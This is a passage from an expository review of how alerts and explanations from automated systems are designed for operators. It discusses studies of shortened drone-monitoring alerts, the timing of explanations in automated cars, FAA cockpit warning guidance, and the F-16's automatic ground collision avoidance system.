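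Operators can reject wrong advice fastest when they already know the fact that contradicts it. A paramedic who learns of a patient's allergy on the way to the scene can refuse a suggested drug at once, without reading the AI's explanation. A pilot who knows before descending that the destination is missing from the runway database already knows a likely cause of a false warning. But the pilot still doesn't know that the ground ahead is clear, so in cloud there is good reason to climb before checking whether the warning is false.

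## Choosing what to show, when, and how briefly

Designers can shorten an alert and save attention by leaving out what the operator already knows, or by teaching the operator more beforehand so that more can be left out. They can also combine several warning systems on one display. When there is too little time for any human response, they can let the machine carry out the escape.

### Leaving out what the listener knows

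A spoken alert has to end before the next one can start. In *Must AI Spell It Out?*, Das, Demberg and Feit (2026) tested a voice assistant that shortens its alerts according to what the listener already knows.

The study's 114 participants each monitored four simulated delivery drones. A grid showed 24 readings, such as each drone's battery level and altitude, which changed every 2.25 seconds. Participants had to click on any reading that crossed its danger threshold. The grid had no colours or flashing symbols, so they could find a problem only by reading the number or understanding an alert. Each scene lasted about 17 seconds and contained three or four problems. A briefing before each scene covered about 75 percent of the coming problems in half of the scenes and about 30 percent in the rest.

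For 56 participants, a standard assistant announced each problem in full (for example, "drone 3, battery low"), in the order they arose. For the other 58, a planner could leave either the drone or the fault out of an announcement.

The planner builds on the Rational Speech Act framework, a mathematical account of how speakers choose their words by predicting what a listener will understand. A common version gives each possible alert u about a problem p the score

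log L(p|u) − C(u)

Here L(p|u) is the probability that the listener will think of the right problem after hearing the alert, and C(u) is the cost of saying it. The probability depends on what the listener expected beforehand:

L(p|u) ∝ S(u|p) · P(p)

P(p) is how likely the listener thought problem p was, and S(u|p) is how likely a speaker is to describe p in the words u.

Suppose "battery low" could mean drone 2 or drone 3, and each 2.25-second step of speech subtracts 0.1 from an alert's score. (These figures are invented.) The short alert takes two steps, and "drone 3, battery low" takes three. If a briefed listener is 95 percent likely to think of drone 3 after the short alert, that alert scores ln 0.95 − 0.2, or −0.25. The full alert scores ln 1 − 0.3, or −0.30, so the short one is better. An unbriefed listener has to guess between the two drones, so the short alert scores ln 0.5 − 0.2,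 or −0.89, and the full alert is much better.

With these penalties, the short alert is the better choice whenever the listener is more than about 90 percent likely to understand it. That threshold would be far too low for a ground warning, where even a few misunderstandings in 10,000 could outweigh the benefit of brevity. Its designer would have to set the penalty for speaking much lower, so that the system left out words only when the listener was almost certain to infer them.

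The planner in the experiment applied this trade-off to a whole scene by choosing the sequence of alerts that should give the listener the most accurate beliefs about the problems critical at each moment. In one scene, the briefing covered drone 1's battery, the wind speed at drone 3 and drone 4's altitude, but not a problem with drone 3's distance. The standard assistant named the first two problems in full and then had time only for a beep. The planner used the same time for "battery", "drone 3, distance" and "altitude".

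| | Planner | Standard assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Problems that participants caught, all scenes | 85.8% | 78.5% |
| After the fuller briefing | 85.7% | 82.4% |
| After the thinner briefing | 86.0% | 74.5% |
| Unbriefed problems that the assistant announced | 94.1% | 38.3% |
| Late problems that participants caught | 89.5% | 47.3% |
| Scenes in which participants rated the assistant helpful | 92.9% | 83.8% |

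The overall difference in problems caught was statistically significant (p = 0.003). Almost all of the gain came in scenes with the thinner briefing, where participants also caught problems about half a second sooner. After the fuller briefing, neither accuracy nor speed differed reliably. Participants with the planner did not rate the task as more mentally demanding or frustrating.

People could usually fill in the missing words. After a short alert, their first click was correct 92.7 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for someone who relied on the words alone. Recordings of short alerts averaged 1.7 seconds, and full alerts 2.8 seconds. Participants took 0.6 seconds longer to find the problem after a short alert ended, but they still found it 0.5 seconds sooner when measured from the start of the alert.

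Short alerts worked less well when they covered more than one problem. Das and colleagues counted an alert as understood if the participant clicked any problem it could refer to. By that measure, participants understood 95.3 percent of short alerts and 97.9 percent of full ones. But when an alert could refer to two problems, participants caught both only 70 percent of the time. A controller who hears "battery low" and finds one failing battery may have no reason to look for another.

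### Shorter wording or better selection

The planner simultaneously changed which problems the assistant mentioned, when it mentioned them and how it worded them. Das and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore cannot attribute the gain to shorter wording alone.

The published alert schedules suggest that choosing which problems to announce mattered more than shortening the alerts. In the ten scenes with the thinner briefing, where participants gained most, the planner shortened only 6 of its 23 spoken alerts, and in seven of those scenes it shortened none. It did better there mainly by leaving out problems the briefing had covered and announcing the unexpected ones in full. In the ten scenes with the fuller briefing, it shortened 15 of 26 alerts, and the gain was small. An assistant that always used full wording but put unexpected problems first might have done nearly as well as the planner.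 The researchers had instead predicted that the planner would help well-briefed people most.

The experiment also made the planner's task easier than it would be in practice. The planner based its estimate of what participants knew on the briefing, and a check before each scene showed that participants remembered the briefing in 88 to 94 percent of trials. A cockpit system would have to infer what a pilot had noticed or remembered, perhaps from where the pilot had looked. If it wrongly inferred that the pilot knew something, it would leave out words the pilot needed.

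Participants caught more problems with the planner, but they did not get a better picture of the scene. When they marked afterwards which readings had become critical, they were no more accurate overall with the planner than without it (p = 0.55). One participant wrote that "each one was forgotten as the next came up." Das and colleagues cannot tell whether participants forgot the wider picture or never formed it. This may not matter for someone who only has to respond, but someone who has to hand over to a colleague needs to know what has happened.

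All the alerts were true, and they described events rather than an algorithm's reasoning. A listener who expects trouble with a battery can fill in what "battery low" leaves out. The listener would have to know how a computer compares escape routes to fill in a shortened explanation of why it chose one over another. The experiment did not test whether people can fill in such explanations.

"Pull up" is a very short alert that leaves out which hill, how far away it is and how hard to pull. It works because pilots have learned beforehand how to respond.

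### Moving the explanation to a quieter time

Operators have little attention to spare in an emergency, but they can learn much of what they want to know beforehand. A pilot can learn in a classroom what a terrain warning measures, how it sets its threshold and when it tends to be wrong, and can review facts about a particular airport before the descent.

For example, a crew whose destination is missing from the runway database can agree ten minutes before landing to obey any terrain warning they get in cloud, even though it may well be false. If the warning sounds, they need only the command. This brings the added delay, in the condition given earlier for adding information, close to zero. It could also reduce wrongful rejections, because the crew decided how to respond to a doubtful warning while they still had time to think.

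Planning ahead can shorten later messages too. Suppose a drone and its supervisor have agreed on 20 minutes of flight to a bridge, 30 minutes of inspection and then a return. After 15 minutes, the supervisor knows without any message roughly where the drone is, why it is there and what it will do next, so the drone has to report only departures from the plan. But the supervisor can't tell from silence whether the flight is going to plan or the radio has failed, and may have a clear but wrong idea of what the drone is doing, with nothing on the screen to correct it.

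The drone-monitoring study gives some indirect support for briefing people early. With the standard assistant, participants caught 82.4 percent of problems after the fuller briefing and 74.5 percent after the thinner one. However, each scene always came with the same briefing, so the scenes with fuller briefings may have been easier. The briefings also predicted specific problems, which is not always possible. A flight crew can prepare for false warnings at a known airport, but not for a controller's unexpected mistake.

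*Look Who's Talking Now* (2019) compared explanations that an automated car gave before and after it acted. Participants preferred a car that explained itself before acting to one that gave no explanation (p = 0.013) and to one that asked permission (p = 0.031). The preference over no explanation disappeared when the researchers averaged the ratings for explanations before and after the action, so the timing seems to have mattered. Participants rated their workload lowest when the explanation came before the action, but the differences in workload were not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

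*Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024) summarises several other driving studies. Koo and colleagues found that explanations could overload drivers of partly automated cars and distract them from driving. Kim and colleagues tested passengers on real roads and found that they wanted explanations in critical and risky traffic rather than all the time. Shen and colleagues found the same for near-crashes and emergencies.

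People therefore seem to want explanations most when they have the least time for them. This may be less of a problem in an automated car, where a passenger can listen while the car brakes, than in an aircraft whose pilot has to carry out the escape maneuver. The driving studies also mostly measured preferences, and "before" usually meant just before the car acted. A briefing an hour earlier, or a training course a month earlier, could work differently because people might forget it.

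When an explanation has to be given during a task, its form can make it less demanding. *Online Explanation Generation for Human-Robot Teaming* (2019) presents three methods for generating explanations, all meant to reduce the mental effort of interpreting them. In tests with people, the methods improved task performance and reduced workload.

The rest of the explanation can wait until afterwards. An automated car can record each action with its reason so that investigators can study them after the trip. After a flight, a crew could go through a terrain warning second by second, see which threshold the aircraft had crossed and compare the computer's data with what they believed at the time. This review can improve their response to the next warning. Debriefing helps human teams. In a meta-analysis by Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, covering 46 samples and 2,136 people, it improved performance by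 about 25 percent on average. Reviews of automated alerts may not bring the same benefit, especially if crews rarely receive a real warning.

Such a review needs a recording, because people may remember little of a busy period, as in the drone study. It also needs to handle false warnings carefully. The three NLR crews who continued their descent through a false ground warning were right about their position. If a debriefing dwells on that, the crews may learn that their judgment is good enough to overrule the next warning.

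None of these studies compared explaining an alert's logic in advance with showing the same explanation on the screen as the alert sounded. The case for explaining alerts in advance therefore rests mainly on how little time crews have during an emergency, and how much of the explanation they would remember is still unknown.

### What US guidance asks of a time-critical warning

US guidance on what cockpits should present at the moment of a warning is largely consistent with this argument. The FAA's *Alert Functional Elements* (2013) compiles regulations and advice from several documents. For an ordinary warning, a general "master" light and sound can attract the crew's attention before they read a message that identifies the problem. For a time-critical warning, such as ground proximity, that sequence may be too slow, so designers should instead provide hazard-specific signals that the crew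 can understand "without further reference to other flight deck indications."

The guidance calls for a distinctive voice message or tone together with a distinctive visual alert in each pilot's main field of view. The visual alert may be a word or a picture, such as a graphic of the climb that TCAS commands. It must be red, it should agree with the voice, and it must disappear once the danger has passed. The FAA recommends that it cover at least two square degrees of the pilot's view, or a patch just under two centimetres square at a distance of 75 centimetres. Designers may leave out the master light if other signals attract attention sooner. If they include it, it should not distract the crew from the emergency.

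Alerts can still include supporting information. The compilation also includes advice that the navigation display should automatically show the appropriate picture when there is a threat, as some terrain displays do. Checklists and detailed system diagrams should appear only when the crew select them or when they are needed for the phase of flight. Pilots must be able to understand the command without the picture, and even then, a picture that appears automatically can draw their eyes at the wrong moment.

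Cautions that may develop into time-critical warnings should use signals that match those of the warnings. A crew who have heard "Caution terrain" then need less time to recognise the warning that follows. However, similar signals may make it harder to tell how urgent each alert is.

A crew may also face several hazards at once. For the most capable class of TAWS, the FAA ranks 23 alerts and callouts. A warning about windshear the aircraft has already entered comes first, and the look-ahead "pull up" comes seventh. TCAS commands have no rank in the list, and a note appears to allow them to sound at the same time as TAWS callouts. In principle, a crew could hear one system call for a descent while the other calls for a climb.

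### Putting several hazards on one display

The Honeywell experiment with overlaid displays, described at the beginning, came from an attempt to prevent such contradictions. Ververs and colleagues' design, Alerting and Notification of Conditions Outside the Aircraft (ANCOA), was meant to collect alerts from separate systems, resolve conflicts between them and rank them by urgency before the crew saw or heard anything. Traffic, terrain and weather could appear together on one map. The most urgent alerts also appeared on the primary flight display, with the name of the threat and an arrow showing which way to escape, and the spoken alert came from the direction of the threat.

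The experiment tested only part of this design. It compared overlaid layers with separate ones. It also compared alerts that had a special tone and icon for each type of hazard with alerts that did not. The overlay lowered workload but, contrary to the researchers' expectations, did not help pilots identify hazards or respond sooner. The special tones and icons had no consistent effect on performance.

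The overlay helped most when pilots had to relate one kind of information to another. In one scenario, pilots had to work out from the winds that a storm growing near their destination, several hundred miles ahead, would move towards the airport. Those with separate layers pressed many more buttons and strayed further from their assigned course and height while doing this. When there was only one alert and nothing to combine, pilots did equally well with both arrangements. A ground warning that needs an immediate climb is usually a single alert like this, so an overlay probably adds little to it.

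Urgent alerts also disrupted pilots' flying more, particularly their control of airspeed. Pilots deviated less from their assigned path when a warning came more than ten minutes ahead. Their largest deviations were turns, even where a much smaller climb or descent would have cleared the hazard. Ververs and colleagues take this as support for adding a side view that shows height. This view might well lead pilots to choose smaller manoeuvres, but it would also give them more to read.

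The experiment did not compare flights with and without the software that resolves conflicts, so it provides no evidence on ANCOA's most ambitious feature. Such software could spare the crew from having to choose between two conflicting commands, but it could also make an error harder to notice. If it suppressed a correct traffic command in favour of a false terrain warning, the crew would not see the contradiction that might have made them suspicious.

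### Letting the aircraft fly the escape

Some emergencies leave no time for even the shortest alert. A fighter diving at 30 degrees and 450 knots loses about 116 metres of height every second. If its pilot took the five seconds that TCAS allows for a response, the aircraft would descend 580 metres before the recovery began, so the warning would have to sound that far above the point where the aircraft had to pull up. Fighter pilots dive towards the ground on purpose, so a warning that early would often be false. It also would not help a pilot who had lost consciousness in a hard turn.

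In 2014 the US Air Force began using the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on its F-16 fighters. The computer continually works out the path the aircraft would follow in an escape manoeuvre and compares it with a stored terrain map. When that path comes too close to the ground, the computer rolls the wings level and pulls up, then gives control back to the pilot. Because it does not have to allow time for the pilot to react, it can wait until almost the last moment, which avoids many of the false alerts an earlier warning would produce.

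The pilot sees very little of this calculation. As the recovery approaches, two chevrons on the head-up display move towards each other, and the recovery begins when they meet. They show the pilot how close the computer is to acting, with no terrain to interpret. They also match the rule that triggers the recovery, and a pilot who sees them closing can pull up before it begins.

The pilot can override an automatic recovery but has no chance to check the command before it takes effect. If the terrain map or the aircraft's estimated position is wrong, the aircraft may pull up when there is no danger, or fail to pull up when there is. An unnecessary recovery usually delays a lone fighter by a few seconds, but it could be dangerous close to other aircraft. Designers therefore need to make unnecessary recoveries rare and the manoeuvre safe in almost any situation.

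Pilots also have to accept the system, or they may switch it off. In a 2016 case study, Joseph Lyons and colleagues found that test pilots' trust in it depended on the absence of unnecessary recoveries, on a manoeuvre similar to one they would have chosen themselves, and on training that demonstrated the system's reliability. Because the training gave pilots reasons to trust the system beforehand, a display didn't have to give them during the dive. However, test pilots know a system much better than most squadron pilots do, and their reports of trust don't show how often a pilot would override a recovery that was needed.

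Airliners have less need for automatic recovery from a dive. They normally stay well away from terrain, so designers can set the warning to sound earlier without making most low flying impossible. In the ridge example, the pilot has 12 seconds after the warning, which is enough to obey a practised command.
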